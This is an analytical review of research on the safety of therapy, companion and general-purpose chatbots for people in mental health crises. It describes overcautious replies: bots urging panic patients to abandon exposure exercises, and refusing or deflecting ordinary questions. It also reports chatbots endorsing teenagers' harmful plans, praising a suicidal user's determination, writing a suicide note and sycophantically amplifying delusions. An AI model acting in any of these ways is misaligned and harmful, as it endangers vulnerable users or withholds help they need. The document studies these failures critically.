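People on a waitlist know they are not being treated, which may affect their mood and how they rate it. Therabot's users also received daily attention, and simply writing about their day might have helped some of them. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, suggested several alternatives to a waitlist for comparison, including a chatbot that discusses something unrelated to health.

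Jacobson's strongest answer is the shortage of care. He estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A waitlist is a realistic comparison for someone who would otherwise wait months. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* adds that long gaps before or between sessions can let symptoms worsen. The shortage is a good argument for offering a supervised chatbot to people who have no other care, but not for replacing a therapist someone already has.

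Jacobson also compares AI therapists to self-driving cars, which people should judge against human drivers, not perfection. The analogy is fair, but applying it requires similar data on AI and human therapists. Police record many car crashes. A therapist's poor reply usually leaves no record, while a chatbot's transcript preserves every mistake. The student trial counted adverse events in both treatments, which is a small step towards a fair comparison.

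Supervision can also make it less clear who is responsible for harm. Jacobson thinks developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes it. But Andrew Trister, the chief medical officer of Verily, told the committee that liability currently tends to fall on whoever deploys a system, not on the company that developed it. A clinician with 150 patients could then be blamed for a sentence she had no realistic chance of reading in time.

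### When caution gets in the way of treatment

Safety measures can make a therapy chatbot so careful that it stops treating the patient. Suppose Marcus has panic attacks and his treatment plan asks him to ride the bus for one stop. At the bus stop, he writes that his heart is racing and he feels as though he might die. A cautious chatbot tells him to go home, breathe slowly and try another day. He feels better at once and comes to believe that leaving kept him safe.

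In cognitive behavioural therapy, once a doctor had ruled out a heart problem, a therapist would usually help Marcus stay with the fear until it eased. Avoiding the bus brings quick relief but keeps the fear going, as repeated reassurance does in obsessive-compulsive disorder. The cautious reply contains no dangerous advice, so a content filter would pass it without alerting a clinician. If the chatbot replies this way every week, Marcus could finish treatment less able to travel than when he started.

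Szoke and colleagues describe a similar problem in depression. If someone says they feel hopeless, a standard filter may make the chatbot list crisis resources instead of helping them examine the thought. But hopelessness is a common symptom of depression that therapy is meant to address. The chatbot should ask directly about suicide and escalate if there is danger, but otherwise continue the session.

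The Rush team's solution is to separate therapy from safety monitoring. An independent monitor would check for danger, so the therapy chatbot could speak more freely, with less need to refuse every difficult subject. But this depends on the monitor recognising bad replies, and the team's monitor missed about a quarter of the bad responses to self-harm.

Clinicians reviewing Marcus's sessions could find the pattern, but only if they checked whether he rode the bus as well as whether the chatbot said anything harmful. A service that counts only dangerous replies would record the sessions in which he abandoned a journey as safe. Trials could also record how often a chatbot helped patients postpone or abandon an exercise, and whether those patients did less in daily life afterwards.

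## Whether risk follows the level of clinical involvement

The three levels suggest that risk rises as a system engages more with the user's emotions and falls as clinicians become more involved. If both predictions were true, a parent or a regulator could judge a product by its level without testing it. But either prediction could fail without the other. For example, companion chatbots could be riskier than plain ones even if supervision did little to help.

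### What a fair test would hold constant

Researchers could test whether emotional engagement raises risk by comparing two versions of one model, one warm and personal and the other plain. The same users would raise the same problems with both, over the same number of messages, so any difference in harmful replies would come from the model's manner. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar experiment by making one Llama model warmer or colder, but they measured attachment and wellbeing and did not count harmful replies.

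Holding the length of conversation constant can understate the risk of a warm companion chatbot, because people may talk to it for longer. Suppose a companion gives one harmful reply in 200 and a plain chatbot gives one in 100. Someone who sends the companion 100 messages a day gets a harmful reply every two days on average, while someone who sends the plain chatbot ten messages a day gets one every ten days. Although the companion is safer per reply, its user gets more harmful replies, so a good test would report harm per reply and per user.

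To test whether clinical involvement affects risk, researchers would keep the chatbot and the patients the same and vary only what clinicians do. Simulated users are much less useful for this. If a clinician phones a patient in the morning, any effect would appear in what happens to the patient, because the call cannot change what the chatbot wrote the night before. Tests that score replies can therefore measure clinical work in a chatbot's design, but they mostly miss live supervision.

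The published comparisons test different finished products on the same cases, so the underlying model usually differs too. As far as the studies report, no clinician monitored the test conversations. The studies mostly compare types of product within one level, emotionally engaged systems, and provide little evidence about how risk differs between levels.

### Companion and general-purpose chatbots in the same crises

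*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, October 2025) tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, 15 companions and ten general-purpose. One researcher played a teenager in three crises, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, which produced 75 conversations. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from.

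General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately in 25 of 30 conversations (83%), compared with 10 of 45 (22%) for companions. General-purpose chatbots referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, and companions did so in 11%. All ten general-purpose chatbots had a published policy on self-harm content, but only seven of the 15 companions did.

This supports the prediction that companions are riskier, but it complicates the idea that emotional engagement is the reason. The paediatricians gave the top empathy rating to 93% of the general-purpose conversations and only 42% of the companion ones. If emotional engagement means responding well to feelings, the more engaged chatbots were safer. The danger may come more from role play and the offer of a relationship than from warmth.

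Company size could also explain the gap. The median general-purpose chatbot had 152 million visits a month and the median companion chatbot had 1.8 million, so the general-purpose developers could probably afford better models and larger safety teams. The 75 conversations also provide less information than 75 independent ones would, because three conversations with the same chatbot are likely to be similar. The gap is probably too wide for this similarity to account for it.

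*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. The researchers, based mainly at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested six products through their public interfaces, with data from May to July 2026. The companion chatbots among them were Replika and Character.AI, which they tested with three different characters.

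A language model played six people, including teenagers, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. It played each person at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts and then with an explicit plan. The researchers kept ten conversations of 20 turns for every combination, 960 in all. GPT-5.4 then checked each reply and flagged any of nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging human contact. The researchers counted conversations with at least five flags as high-intensity harm.

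By that measure, between 76.7% and 92.5% of companion conversations were harmful, depending on the product and character. Among general-purpose chatbots, the rate was 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 82.5% for Grok 4.3, which is within the range for companions.

Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still gave harmful replies, so missed crises were not its main problem. As users moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5's rate of high-intensity harm fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful flags rose from 6 to 18 per conversation. A test that stopped at suicidal thoughts would have understated the gap between these products.

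Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but they did not check GPT-5.4's labels against the transcripts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same company, which may have helped GPT-5.5's score. The simulated users wrote like Singaporeans, including in Singlish, which some chatbots may handle better than others. These problems make the scores too unreliable to rank GPT-5.5 against Claude, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 10% and 90%.

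*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff at the American helpline Crisis Text Line, also concludes that companions tend to do worse in adolescent crises. The review attributes this to a design that puts engagement and emotional connection first, which can conflict with setting limits. This explanation is plausible, but comparing finished products cannot confirm it, because they differ in many other ways.

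### What a mental health label adds

Makers of purpose-built mental health chatbots promise that their products are safer than general-purpose ones. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, they often cite clinical expertise in the design, evidence-based methods and safety protocols. If these measures are real and effective, the purpose-built chatbots should do better than general-purpose ones in the same cases.

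In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers to ten chatbots. Each fictional teenager asked each chatbot to support two harmful ideas, such as dropping out of school during a manic episode or going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases (32%).

However, both of the paper's tables add up to 20. The extra endorsement comes from the companions, which average 3.5 endorsements each in the text and 4 in the table. In the table, the two companions, Nomi and Replika, endorsed 8 of 12 ideas, two therapist characters on Character.AI endorsed 4 of 12, four purpose-built chatbots endorsed 6 of 24, and ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed 2 of 12.

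Companions again did worst, but the purpose-built chatbots did no better than the general-purpose ones. Three of the four purpose-built chatbots endorsed one idea each, the same as ChatGPT, and the fourth endorsed three. One of those three, Life Coach Robin, was a customised version of ChatGPT. The two Character.AI characters both presented themselves as licensed therapists, but one endorsed one idea and the other endorsed three.

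Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month without speaking to anyone. This was the most common mistake, and clinical design should prevent it, because withdrawal is part of depression and a therapist would normally try to reverse it. Several chatbots praised the plan as mature or bold, and some offered to write to her parents to defend it.

Clark chose the chatbots, wrote the cases, played the teenagers and scored the replies. He also praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position, so the 32% figure does not estimate how often they endorse harmful ideas in ordinary use. Some categories had only two chatbots, so choosing one different product could have changed the order of the categories.

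A larger test, published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, had worse results. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent 29 chatbots a series of messages that moved from low mood towards imminent suicide. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 24 were intended for mental health care and five were general-purpose. None of the 29 gave an adequate response. The researchers rated 15 as marginal (lacking in help but not likely to worsen the risk) and 14 as inadequate. When a message suggested that the user was about to act, one chatbot praised their determination and asked about their plans.

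These totals do not separate the two types, but they show that between nine and 14 of the 24 mental health chatbots (38% to 58%) were inadequate. The lower figure applies if all five general-purpose chatbots were also inadequate, and the higher if none were. Being intended for mental health therefore gave users little assurance on its own.

The standard for an adequate response was demanding. Of the 23 chatbots that recommended emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that only just over half of the chatbots found the right number even after learning the user's location. A wrong number is a serious fault, but developers can fix it without making the chatbot better at understanding distress. One of the researchers also wanted chatbots to say plainly that they cannot help and that the user should call a professional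 at once. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' grader gave only middling scores to similar replies.

Liao and colleagues better isolate the effect of the label, because their three Character.AI characters ran on the same model. "Therapist" produced high-intensity harm in 92.5% of conversations, compared with 85.0% for "Best Friend" and 86.7% for "Bully Cheerleader". Replacing professional care was one of the nine harmful behaviours, so the Therapist may have been flagged simply for staying in role, but the label clearly did not make it safe.

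*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a purpose-built chatbot. Slingshot AI trained the chatbot, Ash, on anonymised psychotherapy data and expert-annotated examples. The researchers gave Ash and three OpenAI models the same prompts about suicide and self-harm. Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of them, GPT-5 to 12%, GPT-5.2 to 29% and GPT-5.1 to 44%. For prompts about eating disorders, the rate was 8.4% for Ash and between 18% and 58% for the OpenAI models.

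Ash's safety came partly from answering few questions directly. On the 30 suicide questions that McBain and colleagues had used earlier, Ash directly answered about 5% of the very-low-risk ones, while all three OpenAI models answered every time. Ash answered 27% of the low-risk questions, 18% of the medium-risk ones and none of the high-risk ones. Its caution was appropriate for high-risk questions, but it also meant that a student asking for suicide statistics would usually not have received a direct answer.

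Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The study accessed the OpenAI models through an API, without any safeguards that the ChatGPT app adds. Ash has its own specially trained model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its clinical training from the effects of its developers' other choices.

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) goes much further than this evidence allows in concluding that safety in suicide care depends mainly on "clinical intentionality in design, not the underlying AI technology". It contrasts the 29 chatbots with a version of GPT-4 that scored highly on six measures after researchers adapted it to follow an established method of crisis intervention.

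Those results come from tests with different standards. The review's 11 studies range from a small randomised trial in emergency departments to a survey of Replika users, so the review does not hold the technology constant and cannot show that it is unimportant. Most of the 29 failures also came from chatbots intended for mental health. A fairer reading is that careful clinical work during design can help, but a mental health label is poor evidence that anyone did that work.

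### Separating the product from the model

A mental health app and ChatGPT may differ in purpose, model, instructions and filters at the same time. Developers often build specialist apps on a general model accessed through an API. If they choose an older or cheaper model, the app may do worse than ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to its purpose. Companion app companies also change their models without announcing the version, as Liao and colleagues point out, so researchers often can't tell which model they tested.

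Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, measured how much chatbots' replies differ between public websites and APIs. In March 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama the same 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the website and 100 times through an API, for 30,000 replies in total. The API versions had no added instructions.

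The public versions gave direct answers to very-high-risk questions much less often than the API versions did (4.6% of the time, compared with 24.8%). For high-risk questions, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. Gemini was an exception overall, since its public version gave direct answers slightly more often than its API version. Direct answers are not always harmful, and some of the questions ask for help.

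A small company that builds a wellness app on one of these models does not automatically get the protections in the model maker's own app. Unless the company adds its own, its specialist app could be less safe than the model maker's general-purpose chatbot. Cantor and colleagues expect most such apps to fall between the two sets of figures, because developers usually give the model some instructions.

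Transluce found a smaller difference between apps and API access than Cantor and colleagues did, possibly because it judged whole conversations with people in crisis, while they counted direct answers to single questions. A filter that reliably blocks a single dangerous answer may not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a delusion for an hour.

Instructions can also change a model's behaviour substantially. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models in simulated conversations with teenagers, based on 106 cases written by clinicians. Each model was tested on the cases twice, and the only difference was that one run added a short prompt. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the model to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

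The models failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A model was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a case, so both figures are higher than the failure rate for a single conversation. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies only partly met the standard. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

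A few sentences of instruction can make a model much less likely to invite dependence, without making it better at detecting hints. This is good evidence for part of the claim about emotional engagement, because the model stayed the same while its way of relating to the user changed. The choice of model also matters. Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much wider gap than the prompt's average effect of 18 points. An app that uses a weak model with excellent instructions could easily do worse than one that uses a strong model with none.

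The table gives the main results. The studies measured different things, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Date | Systems | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Published August 2025 | 2 companions, 2 therapist characters, 4 purpose-built, 2 general-purpose | Harmful ideas endorsed | Companions 67%; characters 33%; purpose-built 25%; general-purpose 17% |
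| Wroclaw Medical University | Published August 2025 | 24 for mental health, 5 general-purpose | Adequate response to rising suicide risk | 0 of 29 |
| Brewster and colleagues | Published October 2025 | 15 companions, 10 general-purpose | Appropriate response to a teenager in crisis | Companions 22%; general-purpose 83% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Published January 2026 | Purpose-built Ash; GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Harmful replies about suicide and self-harm | Ash 0.4%; GPT models 12% to 44% |
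| Cantor and colleagues | Tested March 2026 | Five general-purpose model families | Direct answers to very-high-risk questions | Public version 4.6%; API 24.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Tested May to July 2026 | 2 companion products, 4 general-purpose | Conversations with at least five harmful flags | Companions 77% to 93%; Grok 82.5%; other general-purpose 10% to 36% |
| Mock and colleagues | Published November 2026 | 18 general-purpose models | Safety criteria failed with simulated teenagers | No added prompt 43.3%; teen-aware prompt 24.9% |

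The users in these tests are another source of error. Brewster and Clark each had one researcher play every teenager, and that researcher could have unintentionally pushed some chatbots harder than others. Simulated users are more consistent, but a chatbot's replies depend heavily on how the simulated user behaves. Mock and colleagues branched the same conversation so that the teenager either accepted or declined outside help. Without the added prompt, declining raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points.

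The problem is worse among real users because they choose their products. If lonely teenagers prefer companion chatbots and are also more likely to turn down help, companions will have more of the conversations that chatbots handle badly. Supervised services, meanwhile, screen out many high-risk patients. Comparing injuries among users of the two would therefore exaggerate both the danger of companions and the benefit of supervision.

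The evidence that companion products are riskier is fairly strong, though their models and companies may contribute as much to the risk as their emotional style does. The evidence on clinical involvement is weaker. It suggests that clinical design can help and that a label cannot be relied on, but little of it addresses supervision.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to use the same chatbot under different levels of supervision. Experiments of any kind are rare in this field. Diel and colleagues classed only one of the 29 articles they reviewed on mental health support as an experimental study. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective research on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or help-seeking.

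A first stage could use simulated users instead of patients. Researchers would give one model four sets of instructions: a plain set, a set for acting as a companion, a bare instruction to act as a therapist, and a full set that clinicians had written and tested. The same simulated users would talk to all four versions for a fixed number of turns, and clinicians would rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. This would separate the effects of companionship, a therapeutic label and clinical design. Repeating the test on several models would show whether the four versions ranked in the same order each time.

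The second stage would need real people, such as adults with mild or moderate depression. It would add a third group, whose routine conversations nobody reads, to the comparison of daily and weekly review proposed above. Every group would still have a clinician on call for emergencies. Researchers would also give half of each group a warm version of the chatbot and the other half a plain one, to see whether supervision matters more when the chatbot's style encourages attachment.

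The trial should measure both how often the chatbot gives harmful replies and how many patients deteriorate. Harmful replies might be about as common in all three groups, at least early on, because clinicians would read them only after the chatbot had sent them. If harmful replies were similarly common but fewer patients deteriorated under daily review, supervision would be working by limiting the harm those replies caused. If neither measure differed between groups, paying clinicians to read routine conversations would be hard to justify.

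Researchers should also record what the clinicians add. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compares how 17 licensed therapists and chatbots from May 2024 responded to the same scripted messages. The therapists asked for more detail an average of 6.6 times and the chatbots 3.4 times, while the chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions. Newer chatbots may ask more, but if they still miss important questions, a supervisor's main contribution could be to phone the patient and ask those questions.

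Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 4% of patients become seriously worse when nobody reads their routine conversations, and daily reading halves that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,140 people in each group. If the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%, they would need about 11,700 per group. The Therabot trial assigned 106 people to its chatbot, too few to reliably detect either difference even if the trial had varied the supervision.

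Everyone in the trial gets emergency cover because withholding it from some patients would be hard to defend. This means the trial can't measure the effect of emergency cover, which could be the most valuable part of supervision. A health service that was introducing an on-call team anyway could do so clinic by clinic, in random order, and compare patients' outcomes before and after each clinic's start date. The chatbot would have to stay the same throughout, or the effects of an update could be mistaken for those of the new team.

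## Harms that remain under safeguards and supervision

Residual harm is harm that remains possible when a system's safeguards and supervision work as designed. It includes harm from routine errors, because every filter misses some messages and every on-call team misjudges some alerts. It also includes harm to people in danger who tell nobody, since the team can act only on what it learns. Harm from a crashed filter does not count, because the developer can repair the filter.

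| Cause | Example | Why safeguards may not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The user never states the risk | A man asks for help with his CV every night and does not mention that he has stopped eating | There is no message to detect |
| The system withdraws when the user states a risk | A woman mentions past self-harm and gets a kind referral, but no question about it | The reply passes checks for empathy and referral |
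| Reviewers miss alerts or tire of them | A nurse dismisses a real alert after 39 false ones | The software has already done its part |
| Care comes late | Someone feels calmer after each chat and puts off seeing a doctor for six months | Each conversation is harmless |
| The patient uses another product | A patient tells a companion chatbot what he left out of his supervised session | His clinicians cannot see the other app |

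*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can develop even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Counting unsafe replies would therefore miss many of these cases.

### A disclosure that reached no human

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from everyone she knew. She had asked it to act as a therapist called Harry, and she also used it for recipes and cover letters. She died by suicide in February 2025. NPR obtained nearly 1,800 pages of the conversation from her mother, Laura Reiley. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how much danger she was in.

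ChatGPT did some of what OpenAI intended, advising her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact the 988 crisis line. But Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said it should have explored why she did not want to tell her therapist. ChatGPT also wrote the note she left for her parents, which was a failure of its safeguards rather than a harm that remains when they work. Even without that failure, she would have been confiding in a system that could not alert anyone.

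Reiley believes her daughter would have told other people more if she had not had the chatbot. This is possible, but the log is not enough to confirm it. Reiley also describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of her illness, so without the chatbot she might have told nobody.

In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact, which lets a ChatGPT user name someone to notify in a crisis. That person must agree. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team reviews the case. If the team sees a serious concern, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the conversation.

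The feature addresses the right problem, but it depends on users setting it up before they need it. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a contact who declines the invitation could add to a user's distress. She would prefer a trained person to join the conversation. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many users the feature covers or how often a notification leads to help.

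### Use outside the supervised product

Clinicians who supervise a patient's use of one chatbot can be unaware that the patient confides in another. In an April 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 77% of US psychologists said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The share of patients who use AI could be much lower, since a psychologist with 30 patients could answer yes because of one of them.

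The survey may also have attracted psychologists interested in AI. The APA invited more than 22,000 people (Mega Doctor News, *Patients Increasingly Use Chatbots as Therapists, Psychologists Report*), and only about one in 18 replied.

Patients often don't tell their therapist that they use AI chatbots for support. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots this way (*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*). Of the 42 who were or had been in treatment, 35 (83%) had not told their therapist about it.

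Some of those students may have finished therapy before they tried a chatbot. But 21 of the 42 were still in treatment, and even if none of the former patients had told their therapist, at least 14 of those 21 had not either. Most of the 73 rarely used chatbots this way and may not have thought it worth mentioning. Still, the result agrees with McBain and colleagues' finding that most young users tell no one.

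Neither survey measured whether patients of a supervised chatbot also used an unsupervised one. A supervised service could ask its own patients about this every month.

### When a chatbot offers less as risk rises

A model may not respond well even when a user states a risk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) tested how OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in April 2025, responded as a user disclosed more. Forty-three American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

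After each reply, the therapist recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking. The study, presented at the IASEAI conference on AI safety, covers 829 replies from July 2025.

Only 14% of the model's replies included an invitation for the client to continue, and these invitations became less common as the number of disclosures grew. When the seventh disclosure was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%), about a sixth of the chance at the first message.

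The model's replies still nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, and they became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on. But only 41% of replies named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. Replies to the first message acknowledged past self-injury about 85% of the time, but past suicidal thoughts only about 27% of the time.

*An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a summary from Sentio University, one of the two institutions behind the study, overstates the model's withdrawal by comparing it to closing a door. The client could always type another message and get an answer. It may also be appropriate not to invite a longer chat when urging someone to call for help at once. The researchers did not measure whether people in distress would feel rejected, which Ni and Yang expect after an abrupt refusal.

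The study also cannot separate the effect of disclosing more risk from the effect of a longer conversation, because every message added one risk factor. Equally long conversations about something harmless would show whether the model issues fewer invitations just because a conversation gets longer. Only one therapist rated each reply, and other models may behave differently.

Sophie Rottenberg talked with ChatGPT for months, so more invitations to talk would not have been enough. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that cutting off a user in crisis may be harmful. But a chatbot that only keeps talking can leave the user just as alone. A better reply would continue the conversation and encourage the user to talk to a person. For example, the chatbot could ask what makes it hard to tell their therapist and offer to help write the first sentence.

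### What human reviewers can catch

Passing a case to a human helps only if that person has time to read it and can judge the danger. Saltz and Leibowicz, in their primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, stress that nobody can predict with certainty who will attempt suicide. Risk can rise and fall within a single conversation. Past attempts and self-harm are among the best predictors, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

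The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. A reviewer who correctly identified a hundred such people would contact about 96 who would have survived that period anyway. Many of them would still need help. But the reviewer would rarely find out which decisions mattered, so it would be hard to learn from mistakes or stay alert.

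The workload can also be large. Roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users may show signs of suicidal planning each week. If 1% of them had set up a trusted contact and each case took five minutes to review, the 15,000 reviews would take 1,250 hours a week, or about 31 full-time staff. Covering all 1.5 million would take more than 3,000 staff, not counting false alarms. A smaller team would have to review fewer cases or spend less time on each.

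Reviewers depend on software to show them the cases that need review, and the monitoring software tested at Rush missed about a quarter of an AI therapist's bad responses to self-harm.

Escalation has its own risks. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear a call will lead to a police visit or involuntary hospitalization. If users expect a chatbot to trigger the same response, they may stop telling it about suicidal thoughts, and more aggressive escalation could make this more common.

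### Observed harm in patients' records

Health records offer evidence of observed harm that does not depend on news reports or lawsuits. Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness* describes a 2026 Danish study in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. The researchers searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025.

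Researchers searched about 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of these words, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed any disagreements, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders.

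Neither 0.07% (38 of 53,974 patients) nor 30% (38 of 126) is a valid estimate of how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so nobody knows how many patients used one. The search would also have missed notes that mentioned only "Gemini" or "AI". The 126 patients are not a fair sample of users, because staff were probably more likely to write about a chatbot when it seemed to be causing trouble.

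The notes cannot show that a chatbot caused the harm either. The researchers' criteria included delusions about a chatbot, which a patient can have even if the chatbot never sent them a harmful reply. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". There are probably many unrecorded cases of harm, but probably even more unrecorded harmless use. He attributes the rise in notes about possible harm partly to growing awareness among staff.

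*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports on 73 patients with psychosis whose notes concerned AI, found by searching records from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Raters judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", an informal label for psychosis that chatbot use appears to have triggered or worsened. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of talking to a chatbot, and 17 had neutral interactions.

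Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The raters most often classed the chatbot as amplifying an existing problem, which fits the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed. Most cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the study suggests that this model's sycophancy played a part. But more people were using chatbots by then and more clinicians had heard of AI psychosis, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible.

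These records are strong evidence that the problem exists outside media reports, but they do not show how common it is. To estimate a rate, a psychiatric service would have to ask every new patient, whatever their diagnosis, the same questions about chatbot use, and then follow users and non-users over time.

### What a clean test leaves open

Tests of replies cannot rule out rare failures either. Suppose researchers score one reply from each of 12,000 separate conversations and find none harmful. If p is the true chance that a reply is harmful, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 12,000 times. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

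(1 − p)^12,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 12,000 = 1 in 4,000

If a large test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of independent cases. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In the Woebot trial, 2,207 generated replies all passed review, which would give a limit of about 1 in 740 at best.

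The limit is reliable only if the cases are independent and resemble real use. If the 12,000 replies came from 600 conversations of 20 replies each, there would be only 600 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 1 harmful conversation in 200. Reviewers must also recognise every harmful reply. If they caught only three-quarters of them, the original limit of 1 in 4,000 would become 1 in 3,000.

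Even a low rate of harmful replies matters for a popular service. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contained a harmful reply, a service handling 2 million conversations a month would have about 200 such conversations in that time. A test of 12,000 conversations would have about a 30% chance of including none of them, and the company could then truthfully report that it found no harmful replies.

Not all of those 200 harmful replies would lead to an injury, because some readers would ignore the reply, others would not be at risk, and a friend might step in before anyone acted on it. If one reader in 20 was inclined to act, and half of those changed their minds or got help, five people would come to harm. Both fractions are invented, because nobody has measured them. Injuries could also exceed the number of harmful replies, since a user can come to harm through a danger they never mentioned.

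### Comparison with no care

The remaining harm has to be weighed against what would happen without the chatbot. In England, only about half of people with common mental health problems receive treatment, which is still mostly medication, according to Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits, unequal harms* (2026). Someone who would otherwise wait months for help could reasonably accept a small risk from a chatbot that gives them some relief.

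But many users do have other care. Most people in Bernaerts and colleagues' survey, which also included 276 members of the public, were receiving professional support or had received it before. Without a chatbot, a patient with a therapist might confide in the therapist, and other users could turn to a friend or a helpline.

A chatbot can shorten someone's suffering or delay their treatment. Suppose Elena has panic attacks and the wait for therapy is three months. She is better off if a chatbot helps her cope until her first appointment, but if it calms her just enough that she never joins the waiting list, she may still be having panic attacks a year later. In both cases, she might report in a survey that the chatbot helped. Without prospective research on help-seeking, it is unclear which outcome is more common.

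In surveys, more users report benefit than harm. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, Mental Health UK's poll of 2,000 UK adults in autumn 2025, found that 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these, 66% found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, 11% had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

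Verasight's *People often describe their mental-health conversations with AI as beneficial* reports a similar balance among 353 Americans surveyed in September 2025, of whom 55% called these conversations beneficial, 28% neither beneficial nor harmful, and 9% harmful.

The UK figure for psychosis is hard to believe. If 11% of users had worse symptoms because of a chatbot, they would make up about 4% of UK adults, several times the share who have a psychotic disorder. Some respondents may have interpreted the question loosely or answered carelessly. The polls are better evidence that a noticeable minority of users have bad experiences than of what those experiences are.

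Self-report also leaves out people who have died or are too ill to answer. Those who do answer cannot know how they would have felt without the chatbot, and feeling better after a conversation does not mean they have recovered. For example, a man whose chatbot supports his delusion may rate the chatbot as very helpful.

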